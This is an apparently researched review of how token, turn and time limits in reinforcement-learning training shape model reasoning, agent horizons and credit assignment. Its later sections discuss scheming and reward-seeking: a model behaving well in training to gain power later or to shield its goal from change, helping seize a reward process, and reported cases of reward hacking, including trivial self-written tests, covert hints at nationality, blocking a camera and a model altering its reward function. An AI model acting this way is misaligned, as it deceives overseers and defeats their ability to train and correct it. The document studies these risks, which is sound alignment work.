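With a limit of 32,000 tokens, training reduced the average response from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 and the share of truncated responses from 22.6 to 6.5 per cent. The average was still almost twice the training limit of 4,096 tokens, so the model had not learned to stop there. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens still improved the trained model's score by about 10 points, compared with 12 for the original model. On a set of mathematics competitions with up to 65,500 tokens, accuracy was almost the same before training (78.6 per cent) and after (78.4 per cent).

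The short limit was probably not the main reason for the shorter responses. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and on programming with limits of 32,768 tokens, and these models had fewer truncated responses too. The short limit applied to a single move in a game, so its effect may not carry over to a puzzle that needs one long answer. Wang and colleagues used single answers in both training and testing, and in their experiment a limit of 4,000 tokens did shorten responses in other subjects.

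Training can also make responses longer. DeepCoder, a programming model with 14 billion parameters, was trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens and then 32,000, and its developers masked truncated responses. When tested on programming problems, it scored 57.9 per cent with 32,000 tokens and 60.6 per cent with 64,000, twice its final training limit. The model it started from scored 53.0 per cent in both cases. With only 16,000 tokens, though, DeepCoder scored lower than the original model, 45.6 per cent against 50.2, because its longer responses were often cut off.

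Agentica credits the masking, but the results of Liu, Yang and colleagues go against that explanation. Whatever the cause, the scores show that a model can benefit from responses longer than any it produced in training.

### Did the model learn economy or lose a method?

When training with a tight token limit shortens a model's responses, the model may have dropped only text it didn't need, in which case it can expand its reasoning again when a higher limit makes that worthwhile. It may instead have abandoned lengthy methods that solve hard problems, and later training may not bring them back.

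The quick and thorough methods from the section on hard limits show how both outcomes can arise from the same process. Suppose the model uses the thorough method in a share u of its attempts, and training adjusts the odds of choosing it. If J_T and J_Q are the expected rewards of the thorough and quick methods, the push towards the thorough one is

u(1 − u) · (J_T − J_Q)

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the difference in reward is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. With 16,000, it is 0.855 − 0.50 = +0.355. For the same mix of methods, the incentive towards thoroughness is now about seven times as strong as the earlier incentive away from it. This fits the quick recovery in the Skywork experiment.

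But the push also depends on how often the model still tries the thorough method. It is 25 times weaker at u = 1 per cent than at u = 50 per cent. With 16 attempts per group, 15 per cent of groups would contain at least one thorough attempt at u = 1 per cent, but only about one group in 600 would at u = 0.01 per cent. Because a training run has a limited number of steps, a method can be lost in practice even if its probability never reaches zero.

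How long the short stage lasts and how much variety the model keeps during it should therefore matter a great deal. Song and colleagues found that entropy fell rapidly to a low value with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but leveled off with 16,000 or more. He and colleagues prevented such a fall with their entropy bonus, so their recovery may not carry over to a run in which entropy collapses before the limit is raised.

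Some evidence suggests that early success under a short limit can be misleading. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares GRPO with SDPO, a method in which the model learns from its own outputs and tends to reason more briefly. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, SDPO earned more reward early on, probably because more of its responses finished. GRPO later matched it in training and did better on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. However, the two methods differ in more than response length, and neither run was continued with a higher limit.

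On balance, the economy reading fits the evidence better for moderate limits. The Skywork model recovered its response length and matched the accuracy of a model trained without the short stage, and DeepScaleR also improved after an 8,000-token start. The drop to 53.5 per cent in Song and colleagues' last 8,000-token stage is the best evidence that a short limit can damage a model, but they did not raise the limit again to see whether the damage was permanent.

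### Measurements that could tell them apart

Sampling many attempts per problem with a generous token limit would help distinguish a method that has become rare from one that is gone, which average accuracy can't do. If only one method solves a hard problem, and the model uses it in 1 per cent of attempts and it always works, the model will solve the problem 15 per cent of the time with 16 attempts and 92 per cent of the time with 256. A model that had only come to use its slow methods less often would solve nearly as many problems over 256 attempts as the original model, while one that had lost them would fail on particular problems however often it tried.

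A researcher could also give the model the first few thousand tokens of a long, correct solution by the original model and let it continue. If it finishes such solutions as reliably as before, it can still carry out the long method and has only become less likely to choose it. If it finishes them less reliably, the short stage has weakened that ability.

The most useful experiment on recovery during training would switch to the higher limit at a different step in each of several runs and compare each with a run that had the higher limit throughout. If the short limit mainly teaches the model to use fewer tokens, the time needed to catch up should stay fairly short even after a long short-limit stage. If the model is losing methods, that time should rise steeply with the length of the stage, and faster when entropy is low. All the models would need the same test limit, and the results should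 cover individual problems as well as the average.

Response length is a poor measure of recovery because a model can fill the new space with repetition. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) counted the distinct reasoning states in each response. In pilot runs with GRPO and GSPO, this count rose with length (correlation above 0.96), and accuracy improved. But the share of states that were distinct tended to fall, because the model used part of the extra length to repeat itself. If that share dropped sharply after the limit was raised while accuracy stayed flat, longer responses would be weak evidence that the old methods had returned.

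## What sets the horizon for agents that use tools over many turns?

A model that answers a mathematics problem in one response has one limit, the generation budget. An agent works over many turns. In each turn, it writes reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a shell command, then software runs the action and adds the result to the context. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches one of several limits. The main reward still comes at the end and is not discounted, so the horizon depends on which limit the agent reaches first.

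### Four limits on one run

Developers can limit the tokens the model writes in a single turn, the total context, the number of turns and the elapsed time. The context holds the task, the model's text and everything the tools have returned. *SWE-Master* (2026), an open recipe for training software-engineering agents, limits each run to 150 turns, 5,400 seconds and a context of 108,000 tokens.

A time limit can also apply to the checker. When training the coding agent DeepSWE, Together AI limited each patch's tests to five minutes, while the official evaluation allows 30. A correct patch whose tests took ten minutes would have received no reward in training.

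Suppose an agent has a context of 64,000 tokens, 4,000 of which go to the task description, and limits of 60 turns and 5,400 seconds. It writes 400 tokens per turn, well within its per-turn limit.

| Kind of work | Tool output per turn | Time per turn | Turns until the context is full | Turns until time runs out | The run ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 200 tokens | 30 seconds | 100 | 180 | 60 turns (turn limit) |
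| Reading long files | 1,600 tokens | 30 seconds | 30 | 180 | 30 turns (context) |
| Slow tests | 200 tokens | 180 seconds | 100 | 30 | 30 turns (clock) |

The model writes the same amount per turn in all three cases, but its run lasts twice as long in the first as in the other two. When it reads long files, tool output fills 48,000 of the 60,000 available tokens. The model opened the files but didn't control how much text came back. Developers exclude tool output from the loss because the model didn't write it, so training can shorten that output only by favoring actions that return less.

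An agent can easily reach its turn limit before it fills its context. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), Lingxiao Tang, Wei Tao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter coding agent with a context of about 65,500 tokens and a limit of 60 turns. Under ordinary GRPO, the average run took 52 turns and 32,200 tokens, or about 620 tokens per turn. If that count includes tool output, 60 turns at this rate would use about 37,000 tokens and leave more than 40 per cent of the context unused.

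### Halving the context of a search agent

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. Their search engine is sensitive to wording, so the agent often has to rephrase a query many times before it finds the right page. They gave the agent 128,000 tokens of context and kept only the five latest tool results in full. They replaced each older result with a marker but kept the model's reasoning and tool calls.

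They then removed one part of the method at a time. The table gives accuracy on three sets of search questions and the share of runs that produced a valid answer.

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.60% |
| Full method, 128,000 tokens | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.88% |
| Context cut to 64,000 tokens | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 66.97% |
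| 128,000 tokens, all tool results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.00% |

With a 64,000-token limit, training made the model much worse. Many runs kept hitting the limit, and then response length and tool use dropped sharply while reward and entropy fell to near zero. Nong and colleagues interpret this as the agent ending its searches prematurely rather than becoming more efficient.

The result looks more like a collapse of training than the trade seen in Skywork-OR1, where a tight limit made the model finish more often. A third of these runs ended without a valid answer, so the shorter runs did not have a higher completion rate. The reward may have contributed, since it subtracts up to 0.5 for repeated content, which means a short failure can score higher than a long one. If the smaller context also applied at test time, some of the missing answers come from cutoffs in the test.

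Removing old tool results made room for longer searches. The average number of tool calls at test time was 54.9 with this rule and 29.5 without it, although the final context averaged only 19,300 tokens instead of 51,300. (With the rule, 95 per cent of final contexts were below 28,400 tokens, so it is odd that a limit of 64,000 did so much damage. Perhaps the limit also counts the removed text, or perhaps it mattered mostly early in training.)

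Removing tool results can lose evidence in very long runs. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which a removed result had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the model had written the evidence into its reasoning before the result was removed. In the other 11, all of which had more than 40 tool calls, it had not.

### Raising the turn limit during training

A high turn limit wastes compute while the model is still bad at searching, because the model spends the extra turns on searches that lead nowhere. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore raised the limit in stages, as other developers have done with token limits. Their agent answers research questions that involve images. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 demonstrations and then trained it for 25 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The turn limit was 25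 up to step 5, then 50 up to step 15, then 75 for the remaining steps, always with a context of 128,000 tokens.

Average tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. Most runs therefore ended well before the highest limit of 75 turns, which can have affected only the longest runs. The extra turns may still help those runs. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of visual search questions, the final model scored 42.3 per cent in validation with 75 turns and 35.7 per cent in the main evaluation with 50. If the two scores cover the same questions, the last 25 turns added 6.6 points.

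In the main evaluation, which allowed 50 turns, the agent ranked first among agents of seven to nine billion parameters on five of six benchmarks. Those agents differ in data and training method, so the ranking isn't evidence about the schedule. The closest thing to a control is a run that allowed 75 turns from the start. It scored about as well as a run limited to 25 turns at first, then got worse.

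I wouldn't attribute that decline to the turn limit, since the control also kept a form of guidance from a stronger teacher model that the main run dropped after five steps. A run with 25 turns also got worse when the guidance continued. The gain in the last stage of the main run is hard to attribute too, because Tang, Zhang and colleagues had by then returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and strengthened the entropy bonus. The saving in time is clearer, as generating one batch took 14.8 minutes on average in the first five steps and 25.3 minutes afterwards.

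### Training with fewer turns than the test allows

Tang, Tao and colleagues trained their coding agent with a limit of 60 turns and a context of about 65,500 tokens, then tested it with 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens. They say they set the training limits lower because of cost, since GRPO needs several attempts at every task and a test run makes only one.

Training made two passes over 1,058 software-repair tasks, with a reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests. In the paper's own method, one teacher model also writes hints during training, and a separate one improves the agent's tools. The agent keeps the improved tools at test time but no longer receives hints.

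| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.2% | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 47.8% | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| Full method | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

Training under the shorter limits evidently didn't prevent gains under the longer ones. How much it reduced those gains is unknown, because every run in the study used the same training limits.

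A tight turn limit may discourage agents from testing their work. Tang, Tao and colleagues found that an agent trained with GRPO ran its tests 2.87 times per attempt early in the first pass through the tasks and 1.58 times early in the second. Its attempts averaged 52 turns with a limit of 60, so a turn spent on testing may leave too few for the repair, and training could well favor skipping it. In *SWE-Master*, where the limit was 150, runs took more turns as training went on. But the two projects used different models, tasks and rewards, and Tang, Tao and colleagues caution that their figures don't establish why testing declined.

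An agent may also act in the test as if its training limit still applied. If it has learned to hurry once its history is about 50 turns long, it will hurry at turn 50 even when 100 turns remain. Showing it the remaining budget, as *SWE-Master* does after every turn, should help. The improved tools of Tang, Tao and colleagues include a reminder that appears when 30 turns are left (or earlier, if the context is running out). The 30-turn reminder appears at turn 30 of 60 in training but turn 120 of 150 in the test, so an agent that responds to it can use most of the extra turns.

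### Credit across summarized context

When the context fills up, the software can replace old turns with a summary and let the agent continue. This splits the run into segments that each fit in the context window. How far the horizon then extends depends on whether training also applies the final reward to the earlier segments.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, write out the general rule for such runs. Suppose the window holds 32,000 tokens and an agent makes eight attempts at a question, two of them correct. One correct attempt needs three segments. Training then goes as follows:

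1. The agent works until the window is full. The software builds a new context from the question and a shortened history, and the agent continues. This happens twice.
2. The checker scores only the final answer, at the end of the third segment, and gives it 1.
3. GRPO compares the eight complete runs. Their mean reward is 0.25, so a correct run has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58.
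4. Every token the model wrote in any of the three segments gets +1.73. The update raises its probability given the context the model had at that moment, not the complete history.

A search in the first segment thus gets credit for an answer in the third, even if its results are no longer in the context window, so the horizon is the whole run. If the developer had scored each segment as a separate attempt, the first two would have earned zero because they contain no answer, and the horizon would have been a single window.

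If the model writes the summaries itself, their tokens share the advantage too, so training can improve what the model passes on to later segments. Sharing the advantage also reinforces every useless search in a successful run, which is the problem *ECHO* tries to solve.

In *ECHO*, the model writes a one-sentence note after each tool result, and the software stores it with the turn number. When the window is full, the model selects up to eight earlier turns it still needs. The software then rebuilds the context from the notes for those turns and the latest three. It can do this five times, so a run can cover up to 192,000 tokens in six windows.

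*ECHO* then departs from step 4 in two ways. It sets negative advantages to zero, so failed runs no longer update the model. In successful runs, it credits only the final segment, the turns kept in the last rebuilt context, the notes on those turns, and the steps in which the model chose what to keep. For example, a search at turn 4 gets full credit if it finds a name that is still in the agent's notes when it answers at turn 45. A search at turn 9 that only led to a better one at turn 20 gets no credit unless the agent also kept turn 9. The horizon still covers the whole run, but only for actions the agent kept a record of.

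Ignoring failures still leaves the model an incentive to finish, because it makes the average update smaller without changing its direction. With success probability s and a reward of 1 or 0, successful runs have an advantage of 1 − s before normalization, so the average update becomes (1 − s)∇s instead of ∇s. If only some of the tokens are credited, the direction is only approximately the same.

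Xie and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions. *ECHO* answered 43.4 per cent correctly, a method with rolling summaries 36.1 and GRPO without summaries 28.9. The test has only 83 questions, so each method is just six answers ahead of the next. GRPO was also limited to a single window of 32,000 tokens, which may explain much of its deficit. The comparison with rolling summaries is fairer, and *ECHO* used 45 turns per run to that method's 62. Giving all tokens in *ECHO* the same credit lowered accuracy and lengthened runs, which supports the claim that shared credit reinforces wasted searches.

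A rebuilt context isn't as good as a large one. In *RECAP* (2026), which also uses BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO scored 63.8 per cent with a 128,000-token window and 58.2 per cent with a 32,000-token window and summaries. Summarizing doesn't remove every limit either, since the search agents in *RECAP* may take at most 100 steps.

*LEXIHORIZON* includes a more drastic fallback for runs that get too long. It deletes everything except the question and lets the agent start over. The update leaves out the deleted attempt, so credit reaches back only to the latest restart. (In a partial rollout, by contrast, the text survives intact from one training step to the next.)

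### What to do with runs that hit a limit

Some developers mask agent runs that hit a limit, as others mask truncated responses. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* uses a version of this masking, called compact filtering, to train DeepSWE. According to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), masking is usually meant to reduce noise in the reward.

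The same paper warns against masking overlong runs. In its experiments, these runs often came from agents stuck in a loop, and masking them removed the examples that would have taught the agent to stop looping. Loops can then become more common, much as *rStar2-Agent* found for overlong answers.

An agent's unfinished work can also be tested after a run hits a limit, because the work remains in files. In early training for *SWE-Master*, about 20 per cent of runs hit a limit and scored zero, and the average reward fell until training collapsed. When the unfinished work was tested, about 24 per cent of these runs had already solved the task. The agent had often kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting.

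Their solution is to submit whatever is in the files when the limit is reached and give half the normal reward if it passes. This doesn't require a critic to estimate how the run would have ended. At the measured pass rate of 0.243, a truncated run earns 0.5 × 0.243, or about 0.12, on average. If half of the voluntary submissions are correct, the earlier formula puts the weight on finishing at 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38, compared with 0.5 when truncated runs score zero. The rule also encourages keeping the files in working order before the limit, because the patch counts either way. Working until the cutoff earns more on average than submitting now only if it more than doubles the chance that the patch is correct.

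*SWE-Master* masks runs in which the server or the software container failed, because the agent didn't cause the failure. It treats timeouts as the agent's responsibility and gives them a reduced reward, although a slow machine could presumably cause one too.

Practice in 2026 remains divided between penalizing truncation and masking truncated runs. *Long-MDR* deducts 0.1 from a failed run if the agent used up its tokens for a turn without taking an action. Tang, Tao and colleagues treat truncated runs as unusable for training, but they accept a change to the agent's tools only if it raises the pass rate or the share of usable runs and lowers neither. A tool that helps more runs finish in time can raise that share, so the choice of tools restores some of the pressure to finish that masking removes from the model's training.

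## Does the budget limit what a trained model pursues?

Token, turn and time limits determine how long a model can work and which of its successes earn reward, but they may not determine which outcomes it pursues. A model trained on ten-minute tasks could learn to pursue goals for the next ten minutes or for the next ten years.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI system might behave well during training in order to gain power later. That strategy makes sense only for a model whose goals extend beyond the training episode, so he needs to specify where an episode ends. He defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action over which training directly penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. A consequence falls within that span if it actually happens and changes the update by influencing the reward.

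The length of the training run limits how long after an action an event can still affect an update. If a run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action. For an action on 1 June, the limit is one month. The incentivized episode is usually far shorter, because most rewards arrive soon after the model stops generating.

### A short program with late consequences

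A generation budget limits how much the model writes, but not when the checker tests the results. Suppose a model has 2,000 tokens to write a program that keeps a web server running, and it makes four attempts of about 300 tokens each. Two of the programs slowly use up the server's memory and crash it in the fourth hour. The other two keep it running.

If the checker tests the programs after one minute, all four get a reward of 1. Every advantage in GRPO is then zero, so the model learns nothing about memory. With a test after six hours, the two faulty programs get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1, while the sound ones have an advantage of +1, so the update depends on events that happened hours after the last token.

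The table compares these two cases with a long mathematical proof, at a writing speed of 50 tokens per second.

| Task | Tokens written | Writing time | Time of the check | Incentivized episode, from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 20,000 | 6 min 40 s | Immediately | About 7 minutes |
| Server program | 300 | 6 s | After 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| Server program | 300 | 6 s | After 6 hours | About 6 hours |

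The longest response has an incentivized episode far shorter than the longest incentivized episode. Cutting the server program's budget from 2,000 tokens to 500 would not change either of its two rows.

A discount per token wouldn't shorten the six hours either. With γ = 0.9999, 300 tokens take about 3 per cent off the reward, whether the check comes after a minute or after six hours, because the model writes nothing while the program runs. A developer who wants late results to count for less has to discount by the clock. (The five-minute limit on tests in DeepSWE's training restricted consequences in this way.)

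An experienced engineer could read the program, predict the crash and give the same reward six hours earlier. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the update depends on the prediction, not on the crash. By the same rule, a critic that estimates how a truncated response would have ended doesn't extend the incentivized episode past the cutoff.

### What developers call an episode

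Developers normally use "episode" for a natural unit of work with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess, a conversation or one response. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns that it may differ from the incentivized episode. If a developer treats each context window of a summarized agent run as an episode but gives every window the run's final reward, the incentivized episode is at least the whole run.

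His main example is a game in which an agent chooses once a day whether to take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode. Always giving would earn 10 points a day, and always taking would earn 1. Under a basic policy-gradient method, however, each day's reward updates only that day's choice. Yesterday's gift arrives whatever the agent does today, so taking always earns 1 point more that day than giving.

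In tests by Krueger and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith cites, policy-gradient agents learned to take the point. Q-learning agents also ignored rewards from future days, but they sometimes learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that gives on most days usually receives a gift on the days when it gives, which raises the average for giving.

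GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so training on separate mathematics problems probably gives a model no incentive to sacrifice one attempt for the next. The token limit is not the reason. Agents that share a computer might benefit from files left by earlier attempts, depending on the algorithm and on whether the software resets the machine. If a developer trains many models and keeps only the one with the best final score, that selection can also favor giving up early reward for later reward.

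### Two goals with the same reward

Even a precise boundary for the incentivized episode doesn't determine what the model pursues. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins during those ten minutes, or of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals can lead to the same behavior during the ten minutes, in which case they earn the same reward.

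In the earlier comparison of a quick and a thorough method, the push towards one of them was u(1 − u) times the difference in expected reward. If a model acted on each coin goal in some of its attempts, that difference would be zero, so the push would be too. Training on reward alone therefore doesn't favour either goal. Something else determines which one the model learns, perhaps which the network can represent more simply. Carlsmith allows that one could then say training "selects for" the unlimited goal, but coins collected after the window would still not have affected the update.

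The two goals stop earning equal reward when they lead to different actions inside the window. Suppose both normally yield 10 coins, but one attempt in twenty offers a machine that costs 4 coins and pays out only after the ten minutes. A model with the unlimited goal buys the machine and finishes that attempt with 6 coins. It averages 9.8 coins over all attempts, while a model with the ten-minute goal averages 10. If the developer offers the machine in every attempt, the gap grows from 0.2 coins to 4, and the training pressure against the unlimited goal becomes twenty times as strong.

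Carlsmith recommends this kind of adversarial training but warns that it may fail once a model understands that it is being trained. Such a model might decline to buy the machine because buying it would lead training to change its goal. A model with either goal would then earn 10 coins again, so training could no longer distinguish between the two goals.

### Would a goal outlast the episode?

Carlsmith's simplest reason to expect goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", and nothing in that goal makes a solution worthless after five minutes. Similarly, a token limit can teach a model to use few tokens on a solution without teaching it that the solution stops mattering when the tokens run out.

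A model may also lack any notion of calendar time while its goals are forming. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes, its budget in training. In deployment, 100 clicks might take two minutes, or two weeks if the user is slow to reply. He thinks this mismatch makes goals beyond the episode more likely, since keeping a goal within the episode means keeping it within a period of calendar time. But a goal can be limited without reference to time, as when a model aims to give an honest reply and is indifferent to its consequences.

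Finally, long-term goals might emerge if a model reflects on its jumble of learned impulses and tries to make them coherent. Some people have come to care about the very distant future in this way, although evolution never selected anyone for effects a trillion years away. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this comparison because many people never reflect like this, and many who do still choose to focus on the near term.

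However, training doesn't directly push a model towards long-term goals, and it penalizes them whenever they reduce reward. A model that spent its five minutes on a public letter urging mathematicians to solve the problem within a century would earn no reward. Even a milder long-term goal may lead the model to waste effort on results that can't affect its reward.

How much the penalty matters depends on the training tasks. Competition mathematics rarely offers a choice between answering now and securing a better result next year, so a model with an unlimited goal would seldom lose reward because of that goal. The penalty might matter more for an agent that manages files or money.

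Training could also create a long-term goal because of how that goal affects behavior. A model with a poorly fitting short-term goal would get more reward if it had a long-term goal and behaved well to protect that goal. But gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, each of which would have to increase the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny adjustment to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family could make him care about the distant future. He doesn't rule out a similar change in a neural network, because small steps in a space with so many dimensions can have surprising results.

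### Do longer episodes make long-term goals more likely?

If training rewarded a model for the results of its actions a month later, it would still put no direct pressure on the model to care about the next century. Carlsmith therefore thinks that the basic argument against longer-term goals applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month. But he expects longer episodes to make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model would get more practice in reasoning about distant consequences and know more about them, which would help it pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model used to thinking a month ahead is more likely to drop the time limit altogether, but admits that he can't justify this.

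Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks the limit matters more. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that developers may train models over a week or a month at most. If the feedback is flawed, he expects by default a model that seeks a high score over that period, not one with goals ambitious enough to motivate taking over the world. He considers generalization from short tasks to long-term goals plausible, because he has no argument that rules it out, but he doesn't expect it by default.

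Carlsmith doesn't claim that long-term goals are the default either, which narrows the disagreement. He also thinks a model that pursued only reward within a month could still be dangerous, since it would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would bring it more reward within that month.

Long episodes also slow training. To train a model to maximize a company's profit over a year, a developer would have to wait a year for each reward. Carlsmith expects developers to reward short stretches of work instead, based on whether the work seems likely to increase profit later. The budget and the incentivized episode could then both be minutes long, even though the developer is deliberately trying to give the model a goal that covers a year. He thinks this might go wrong because predictions are noisier than outcomes. An assessor may be able to tell that a plan will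 probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will do widespread harm along the way.

### Does the model pursue the reward itself?

Shah's prediction concerns a model that seeks a high score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that training naturally produces such a model. He describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot's habits of recognizing, picking up and binning trash become stronger, but the robot won't necessarily want someone to press the button.

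Turner's argument resembles the gold-coin case. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. These aims could also differ in how far ahead they extend. An agent that seeks the reward for its current attempt has nothing left to pursue once it gets that reward, while one that wants the trash in the bin may still want that next week.

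In the comments under the essay, Paul Christiano expects gradient descent to favor reward-seeking over time, because a model that understands its situation well will get more reward by choosing whatever brings it than by trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes answers that a model may adopt the task as its goal early in training, while completion and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden finds this less plausible when reward always deviates slightly from any other target, as it does when people rate the answers.

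A token limit creates a deviation of this kind, because a model that aims only at correct answers will sometimes exceed the limit and miss reward that a model aiming at reward would get. But training can recover most of that reward by making the model write less, without the model representing reward or the limit.

Turner later kept his central claim but withdrew one argument for it. He had assumed that an agent's main goals take shape early in training, before it learns about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training. He distinguishes it from exploiting a badly specified task, which models often do, for example by writing the expected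 test outputs straight into a program.

Even a model that does seek reward might care about what happens after its attempt ends. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers a case in which developers or future AI systems compute and give a reward long after the work is done. If a model expects and values such a reward, its aims extend to that later date, even if no update in its training ever depended on a reward given that late.

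### Restricting the horizon on purpose

Developers limit tokens mainly because computation is expensive, and this shortens the horizon. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately restricts the horizon to try to prevent plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward at a later one.

They divide a task into steps, each of which ends with a reward or a response from the environment. Ordinary training credits an action with its return, which includes the rewards of later steps. MONA credits the action at step i with

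r_i + a_i

Here r_i is the reward for that step and a_i is approval, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. Rewards from later steps don't count, as if γ were 0 between steps. The tokens within a step still share its reward. A mathematics problem answered in one response would count as a single step, so MONA would leave the horizon at the full token budget unless the developer split the response into several steps.

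In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten test cases, which another language model scores for validity and correctness. It then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Neither reward depends on whether the tests cover the whole problem.

Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 in the first step. The program then passes 50 per cent of the tests if they are thorough and 95 per cent if they are trivial. In ordinary training without a discount, thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and trivial tests earn 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, so training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, both earn 0.9, so training favors neither.

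Farquhar and colleagues found the corresponding difference over ten runs of each method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

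A tighter token limit would not have had this effect, because the tests still receive credit for the program's reward under any limit with room for both the tests and the program.

Another of their tasks shows how a late consequence can affect what a model learns despite a short horizon. The model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but training with MONA did not.

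The hints came back when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the reward for that step now depended on what happened next. The server program has the same structure, with a short action whose reward depends on a later result.

MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee anything about the model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" from other training might pursue plans that MONA never rewarded. Carlsmith's concern about short episodes also applies, because approval encourages the model to do what looks useful for the future. Under MONA, a model also can't learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems.

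### What the evidence can show about goals

None of the experiments described so far varies the generation budget in training and then measures how far ahead the model's goals extend. The closest experiment is a small grid game in *MONA*, which varies the number of steps that training optimizes. The agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects this. It can earn more by using one block to obstruct the camera and then pushing both into the hole. Each block adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so a 10-move honest solution would score about 0.9 and a 30-move cheat about 1.7.

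With a longer optimization horizon, the agent became more likely to obstruct the camera. But in the main version of the experiment, the agent is a table of values that the software computes for every state. It maximizes the return over the chosen number of steps by construction, so it has no learned goal that could extend beyond those steps. The question for a language model is whether it learns such a goal.

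The experiments on response length don't settle the question either, because they measure when models tend to stop. The Skywork model's responses stayed short, for example, but that is weak evidence about whether it is indifferent to later events. A model could use 200 tokens to schedule a task for next year, or use 30,000 on a crossword with no interest in anything beyond it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained for long-running tasks and had the opposite habit. It kept trying where earlier models gave up, but OpenAI does not give the length of its training episodes.

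Reward-seeking is also hard to identify from behavior. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong general drive for reward, but it doesn't show what the model pursued instead. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or be using a common phrase for doing well. OpenAI defines reward-seeking to include both models that value a grader's approval in itself and models that use it to protect another objective. Both kinds could behave identically in training, but the second might have a goal that extends far beyond training.

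*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that reward-seeking, a collection of learned habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can each produce behavior that training favors. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives.

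A direct test would train copies of one model on the server task and change one limit at a time. Two copies would have budgets of 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, both with a check after one minute. Another two would each have a budget of 2,000 tokens, one with a check after one minute and the other with a check after six hours. All four would then choose between two programs, one that works better today and one that works better next month. The programs would be the same length so that a preference for short responses couldn't be mistaken for a preference for early results.

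If the budget affects how far ahead a model's goals extend, the two models in the first pair should choose different programs, and if the timing of the check affects this, the two models in the second pair should differ. The researcher would also have to ask each model what the programs will do in a month, since a model trained on later checks may just be better at predicting that. The models would also have to believe that nobody will grade the choice. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes the need to instill such beliefs as a basic difficulty for any behavioral test, because a model that thinks about its graders may choose whichever program it expects them to prefer.
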